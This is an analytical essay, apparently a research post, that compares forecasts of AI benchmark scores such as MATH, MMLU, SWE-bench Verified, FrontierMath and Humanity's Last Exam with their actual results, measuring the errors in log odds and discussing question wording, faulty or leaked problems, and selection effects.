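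Other readers disagreed. One thought calculators should count, given the benchmark's purpose, and argued that the distinction was artificial because a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model. The creator answered that an exam's ban on calculators doesn't ban mental arithmetic. Either rule would have worked if forecasters had seen it. At least one other public prediction about MATH, that a model would pass 90%, included the ban in its wording.

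Questions also differ on whether a model's best score from repeated attempts counts. AI Digest's survey excluded best-of-five scores on SWE-bench Verified, but Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a copy of the survey's RE-Bench question, allows the best of several attempts because the human engineers can also see their scores as they work. This made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the starting record of about 0.6 by keeping the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task, according to Binksmith and colleagues.

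The survey also excluded any system whose computing cost more than paying a human to do the same work. Claude's attempts cost an estimated $1,300, compared with $1,500 for an engineer's eight-hour run, so the record narrowly qualified. The organizers had to guess the cost of o3's 24% on FrontierMath and marked the score as unconfirmed.

### Scores that nobody measured

AI Digest asked for the best average score on RE-Bench's seven original tasks, but the question resolved at 1.13, one model's average on only five of them. If that model had averaged 0.5 on the other two tasks, its overall score would have been 0.95. If it had averaged 1.5 on them, its overall score would have been 1.24. The two missing tasks therefore determine whether the median forecast of 1.1 was too high or too low.

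Leaving out tasks can raise or lower a benchmark result, but leaving out models can only lower the record, because an untested model might have beaten it. Forecasts scored against a record that is too low look higher, relative to the truth, than they were.

Later corrections to a score can matter just as much. When Epoch AI first published its review, OSWorld stood at 66.3%, which made the median forecast of 60% look 6.3 points too low. The revision to 72.6% doubled the error. Epoch AI also reports that a major update in July 2025 altered most of the test's tasks, and that about 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web. The starting score of 24.5% and the human score of 72.4% therefore come from a partly different test than the final score.

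Two organizers can also use different results for the same benchmark. AI Digest resolved its survey's FrontierMath question at 40.7%, which made the median forecast of 40% nearly perfect. The page for Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved "no", mentions a recent result of 49%. If that result came from the same problems under acceptable conditions, the survey median was 9 points too low.

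### Faulty problems and leaked answers

If some of a test's problems have wrong answers or impossible requirements, the highest score a model can legitimately reach is below 100%. Forecasters who don't know this will tend to overpredict as the record approaches that maximum. For example, a gain of 1 in log odds raises a record of 80.9% to 92% if the maximum is 100%, but only to 83% if the maximum is 84% and the log odds are calculated from the share of solvable problems solved.

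Respondents to the 2025 survey had little reason to expect a maximum that low on SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers had reviewed every candidate problem before OpenAI released the set, and Epoch AI had described the error rate as relatively low. Then, in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the audit behind the 84% estimate. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found three kinds of fault:

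- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded details that the description never gave. One set of tests imports a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One description covers a single bug, while the tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.
- Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

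A ceiling of 84% would explain why the survey's median of 88% was too high, but leaked answers complicate that explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software in which the required option appeared. These problems make up 6.2% of the test, so leaked knowledge may have added up to about six points to that model's score. Faulty problems lower the record score and leaks raise it, and their net effect on the 80.9% that settled the survey is unknown.

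OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Any open question about the record score now depends on the companies that still publish theirs. Mythos Preview later passed 84%, so that figure was not a firm limit.

Some forecasters ignore limits that are easy to find. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's average of the estimated maximum scores on the benchmark's seven tasks. On the FrontierMath question, by contrast, Metaculus users cited an error rate of about 10% in the problems as a reason to doubt that any system would pass 85%. At that error rate, a system would need to solve 94% of the valid problems.

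### Moving tests and inside knowledge

The Forecasting Research Institute's LiveCodeBench Pro question can't resolve below GPT-5.2's 33%, whatever models score on later problems, and this rule favors high results. Suppose a model has a steady 20% chance of solving each hard problem, and each quarter brings 15 new ones. Its chance of solving at least five in a given quarter is 16%, but its chance of doing so in at least one of four quarters is 51%, which would bring the record to 33% without any progress. Part of a miss like the panel's low forecast can therefore come from the counting rule, though this doesn't excuse the forecast, since panelists could have allowed for the rule.

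A forecast can also be judged against a result that someone already knows. The Hypermind participant who had seen GPT-4's MMLU score months early also took part in the 2022 tournament, and he withdrew from the question there too. Readers of his account disagreed about whether he should have withdrawn. One said that prediction markets encourage insider trading and that he preferred the more accurate forecast. Another replied that insider trading wrongs the company that shared the information, whose employees and testers have promised to keep it secret.

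Having insiders withdraw is the better policy for measuring how well outsiders foresee progress. One insider among 60 or 70 forecasters would hardly move the median, but could win a good share of the prize money. Withdrawal doesn't solve the larger problem that companies choose when to publish, so forecasting the best public score partly means forecasting release schedules.

### What a good question specifies

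Even careful organizers write questions that they later have to annul. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and they estimate a rate of about 4% for questions written by their own AI system. In a sample of 100 of the AI-written questions, an expert annulled three, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data series and two because the named source didn't publish the required figure.

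The cases above suggest what to write down before forecasting opens:

- The source and the moment. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) names the dashboard, the column and the hour (about 5 p.m. Eastern time) that will decide its question on a test called Humanity's Last Exam. The price of this precision is that a strong model missing from the dashboard won't count.
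- Which measurement wins when several exist. In November 2025 Bayesian, a pseudonymous question writer on Manifold, had still not decided between Epoch AI's independent test, which used weaker supporting software, and the highest score anyone reported. The fallback was to ask someone uninvolved to guess.
- Tools, number of attempts and cost, all in the question's own text.
- The exact problems. AI Digest fixed its Cybench question to the 40 tasks in the original paper, but the winning score was 32 out of 39. The missing task leaves the true figure between 80% and 82.5%, which is a small enough range not to matter.
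- What happens if the test changes. Manifold's time-horizon question switches to a new METR task set if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty". METR moved to a larger task set in late January 2026 and added much longer tasks in November, so Lifland, who has the final say, will have to decide which version qualifies.
- What to do about late results and leaked answers. The same question lets him include a model released in 2026 but tested afterward, and lets him adjust or disqualify scores inflated by training on the tasks.
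- Several dates, or a trend, wherever a record tends to move in jumps.

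## Whether the bias persisted, shrank or reversed

Contests differ in wording, timing and rules, so any comparison of their errors is rough, but log odds at least put percentage scores on one scale. The error is the log odds of the result minus the log odds of the median forecast. For Cybench in AI Digest's 2025 survey, the median was 62% and the result 82%:

ln(0.82/0.18) − ln(0.62/0.38) = 1.52 − 0.49 = +1.03

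A positive error means that AI did better than forecast. Here the error in log odds was 1.03, so the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks was e^1.03, or 2.8, times what the median forecast implied. The OSWorld forecast missed by almost twice as much as the SWE-bench Verified forecast in percentage points, but by nearly the same amount in log odds.

### The errors side by side

The table below includes one new forecast, for Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), the median forecast from 14 people was a best score of 64.6% by the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the Center for AI Safety's dashboard with 38.3% on February 2, 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). The Metaculus question may count results that the dashboard leaves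 out, so the gap between the two figures only approximates the forecast's error.

The table omits RE-Bench and QuALITY, which use other scales, and the Metaculus tournament, which mixed percentages with game points and other units. It also omits Metaculus users' MMLU forecasts for 2024 and 2025, because their errors depend on whether scores obtained with majority voting count.

| Test and due date | Forecaster | Months ahead | Median | Result | Error in log odds |
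|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, mostly generalists | 9 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.9 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | 9 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.4 |
| Something-Something v2, June 2022 | Hypermind | 9 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 robustness, June 2022 | Hypermind | 9 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.2 |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind | 10 | 64.1% | 69.6% | +0.2 |
| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus crowd | 11 | 74% | 69.6% | −0.2 |
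| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt, AI researcher | 11 | 73% | 69.6% | −0.2 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind | 10 | 72.5% | 86.4% | +0.9 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Metaculus crowd | 11 | 83% | 86.4% | +0.3 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Steinhardt | 11 | 82% | 86.4% | +0.3 |
| MATH, June 2024 | Metaculus crowd | 11 | 88.9% | About 91% | +0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, December 2025 | AI Digest, AI-focused volunteers | 11–13 | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
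| Cybench, December 2025 | AI Digest | 11–13 | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |
| OSWorld, December 2025 | AI Digest | 11–13 | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| FrontierMath, December 2025 | AI Digest | 11–13 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, December 2025 | Metaculus crowd | Up to 9 | 64.6% | About 38% | −1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), December 2026 | LEAP, broad expert panel | 12–13 | 14% | At least 33% | At least +1.1 |
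| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind | 21 | 21% | 69.6% | +2.2 |
| MATH, June 2024 | Hypermind | 33 | 31% | About 91% | +3.1 |
| MATH, June 2025 | Hypermind | 45 | 52% | At least 94.8% | At least +2.8 |
| MATH, June 2024 | Metaculus crowd | 23 | 83% | About 91% | +0.7 |
| MATH, June 2025 | Metaculus crowd | 35 | 88% | At least 94.8% | At least +0.9 |
| MATH, end of 2024 | XPT, AI experts | 26 | 80% | 94.8% | +1.5 |

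### Lead time

The first 17 forecasts, made about a year ahead or less, have an average error of +0.3. The last six, made 21 to 45 months ahead, average about +1.9. All six are for MATH, so the gap may be due more to that test than to lead time.

The Metaculus crowd's forecasts of July 2022 allow a cleaner comparison, because the same people forecast three dates at once. According to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, their median forecasts implied that the log odds of the MATH record would rise by 1.0 in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The actual rises were 0.8, 1.5 and at least 0.6. The crowd judged the first year well but wrongly expected progress to fade after that.

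In the Metaculus tournament, by contrast, the benchmark forecasts with the longest lead times were the least biased. But researchers had largely stopped working on several of those benchmarks. Forecasts made two or three years ahead are probably too low for benchmarks on which labs are still trying to raise scores, and too high for ones they have abandoned.

### Who made the forecast

Different groups have seldom forecast the same test at the same time. The best comparison is from June 2023, when Metaculus users and Steinhardt each missed by about 0.25 on average and Hypermind's generalists missed by nearly 0.6. In the XPT, the AI experts gave more probability to the eventual results than the superforecasters did. In both comparisons, people who follow AI closely forecast better.

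For results due after 2023, no two groups in the table forecast the same test and date at about the same time, so their errors are hard to compare. AI Digest's volunteers have an average error of +0.3 and the expert panel's only error is at least +1.1, but scores on the panel's test started near zero, where forecasting is hardest. A platform's past accuracy also doesn't reliably carry over to later forecasts. Metaculus users did well in 2023 and 2024, then overshot on Humanity's Last Exam by more than any other forecast in the table. Only 14 people had forecast by then. Once 24 had, the median was down to 49.3%, which more than halves the error.

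Superforecasters seem to have become less cautious relative to experts. In the panel's fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute still found that experts tended to predict more progress where the two groups disagreed. But the institute has also asked panelists twice how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. In the spring survey, the superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts expected.

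### Where the score started

Three of the short-range forecasts were for tests where the record score was below 10% when the question opened (MATH in 2021, FrontierMath and the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems). Their average absolute error was 1.0, compared with 0.4 for the other 14 forecasts. The MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts were far too low. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but only because it combines early answers that were about 1.7 too low with later ones that were about 0.4 too high. On all three tests, forecasts made before the first big jump in scores were too low.

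Near the ceiling, small differences in score produce large errors in log odds. If a forecaster predicts 96.8% and the result is 94.8%, her error is 0.5, the same as the survey's error on SWE-bench Verified, although a few faulty problems could account for that two-point gap. A close forecast near the ceiling also reveals little if it is made late. The crowd's final forecast on Barnett's MATH question is an example, since the question stayed open until the day it resolved.

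Forecasting on elifland's question about the hard part of QuALITY also stayed open until the end, yet the crowd's last median was about 11 points too high. Forecasters may have assumed that stronger models would raise the record, but few people were still publishing scores on the test.

### Year by year

The short-range forecasts due in 2022 had an average error of +0.6, and those due in 2023 had an average error of +0.2. For the four survey tests due in 2025, the average error was +0.3, or zero if Humanity's Last Exam is included. The only row for 2026 has an error of at least +1.1, and this year's results have also exceeded several forecasts of time horizons and revenue.

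Steinhardt hoped in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that a year of practice would bring fewer surprises. The errors did shrink on average, though Hypermind's error on MMLU doubled. But the conclusion that forecasters were badly biased in 2022 and then improved depends heavily on the date of one announcement. If Google had announced Minerva one day later, the MATH error for 2022 would have been −0.7 and the year's average −0.1.

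### How many separate surprises there were

The 17 short-range forecasts cover only 13 results. AI beat the median forecast on nine and fell short on three, while forecasts of the 2023 MATH score fell both above and below it. If the 12 clear results were independent and AI were equally likely to beat or miss the median on each, it would beat the median on nine or more about 7% of the time. That would be modest evidence that forecasts tended to be too low, but the results are not independent.

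New language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU in 2022, and GPT-4 did so again in 2023. OpenAI's o3 announcement raised the reported scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified on the same day. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five tests are quite correlated across models, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability.

This overlap makes the tests less informative than the same number of independent tests. By a standard formula, the mean of n errors with average correlation r is as informative as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the four survey tests in the table would be as informative as 1.6 independent tests.

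The true correlation may be lower than that, because correlated scores don't have to produce correlated errors. Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench score was slightly above the survey's median forecast, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam was far below the Metaculus crowd's forecast. Forecasters had different starting figures and expectations for each test, so the same model could exceed their forecast on one and fall short on the other.

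The rows reflect about four separate surprises: the language models of 2022, GPT-4, the first reasoning models, and the stronger systems of late 2025. That is too few to reveal a trend in the bias. Even if the four survey errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for their average would run from −0.8 to +1.4, which includes both zero and the 2022 average. Reliably detecting a bias of +0.3 when single errors vary by about 0.7 would require more than 40 independent questions, which would take more than eight years to collect in a survey with five benchmark questions a year.

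Five of the 17 forecasts in the table were too high, so forecasts made about a year ahead are not always too low. The bias has not clearly reversed either, because most of the largest misses are still underpredictions.

### Which tests and predictions get counted

Benchmark designers choose problems that current models fail. For Humanity's Last Exam, they rejected any question that an AI could already answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models initially scored 2.7% and 8%. Such screening can make scores jump from one model to the next without any progress. Suppose two models each solve 30% of a large pool of questions, independently of each other. If the designers discard every question the first model solves, it will score about zero on the rest, while the second will still score about 30%. Screening against several models reduces this effect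 but doesn't remove it.

Contest organizers then favor these new tests because questions about nearly perfect scores aren't interesting. This weights the table toward the part of the curve where errors are largest.

Reviewers also write about some results more than others. The Forecasting Research Institute publicized the panel's miss on LiveCodeBench Pro about a year before the question was due, which it could do only because the forecast was too low. The overpredictions on Humanity's Last Exam and QuALITY are recorded on Metaculus' question pages, and nobody appears to have published a review of either.

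Graders can also change which predictions they count. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how fast AI is progressing relative to its *AI 2027* scenario rose from about 65% to about 75% within months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures the group includes and how it combines them. Part of the rise may come from a change of sample, because the group had dropped the scenario's benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one for SWE-bench that had forecast faster progress than occurred.

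Selection is strongest among predictions people make in public. In *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, Jessica Taylor grades 12 predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated AI progress, including one that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One was partly right, and the skeptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four of a set of hard tasks. The last, Taylor's own, underestimated language models.

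The only benchmark score among them was a forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Taylor puts the result at 37.2%. The error of −1.6 is in the same direction as the Metaculus crowd's, but larger. Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive. Her list therefore shows that bold claims tended to be too high, which is compatible with contest medians being slightly too low. A reader proposed collecting and automatically grading every testable prediction by the 100 or so most prominent AI commentators, which would reduce the selection within that group.

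### Intervals that are too narrow

A forecaster can be overconfident without being biased, and the errors in the table don't distinguish the two. The Hypermind crowd's median for MMLU in 2022 was off by only 0.4 in log odds, but the result fell outside the crowd's 90% interval. The Metaculus crowd's median for Humanity's Last Exam was off by 1.1, but its forecast was wide, with the middle half of its probability between 50.6% and 75.1%. If that forecast was a bell curve in log odds, the result was at about the 9th percentile, inside a 90% interval.

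Two forecasts of the 2024 MATH record had similarly low medians, but the wider one gave a higher probability to a score as high as the actual record. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt's median of 80.7% was almost the same as that of the XPT's AI experts, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. The record of 94.8% was almost exactly at the experts' 95th percentile, while Steinhardt's distribution gave roughly a one-in-seven chance of a score that high.

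Forecasters were also overconfident when their forecasts were too high. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found that when AI fell short of the median forecast, the result was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, the second range would be four times as likely as the first. He also judged that none of the largest surprises were near misses, in which a new result arrived just before the deadline.

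By 2025 the problem had eased on benchmarks, at least among AI Digest's respondents, whose 80% intervals contained the results about 81% of the time. The rate was lower on the two questions about AI's wider effects, at 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern.

### Benchmarks against real-world measures

Before 2023, Metaculus users underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated most other measures, including computing power, publications and, less clearly, the value of technology companies. In 2025, AI Digest's respondents were close on benchmarks overall, but they underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was 1.9 times their median forecast. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem, which was less than a third of their median forecast.

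Forecasters also somewhat underestimated how likely OpenAI's risk ratings were to rise. Epoch AI graded forecasts of three increases, and all three happened. If the forecasters' probabilities had been right and the events independent, the chance of that would have been only about 12%.

The bias in financial forecasts appears to have reversed partly because the questions changed. The tournament asked about Alphabet's market value and technology's weight in a stock index, which can fall when investors sell shares for reasons unrelated to AI. AI companies' revenue is a more direct measure. Forecasts of AI spending were already low in 2022, when both XPT groups expected far slower growth in the cost of training runs than Epoch AI did. Forecasters overestimated attention to AI both times, expecting too many research papers before 2023 and too much public concern in 2025.

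Epoch AI suggests that respondents predicted real-world effects less accurately partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become more impressive at the pace predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but more useful at the pace predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible counterexample. Respondents greatly underestimated revenue, even though Epoch AI considers them more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone.

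Errors in forecasting public concern may be partly due to how it is measured. Public concern was also the largest error in *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project now wonders whether it picked the wrong survey, because AI seems much more prominent to the group than it did a year ago.

Revenue forecasts have continued to run low in 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed the figure that the expert panel's superforecasters expected for December. Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project still expects the pace to drop soon, so its model's median estimate of current growth is five- to sevenfold. In 2022, the Metaculus crowd made a similar assumption about progress on the MATH benchmark, and its medians for 2024 and 2025 were too low.
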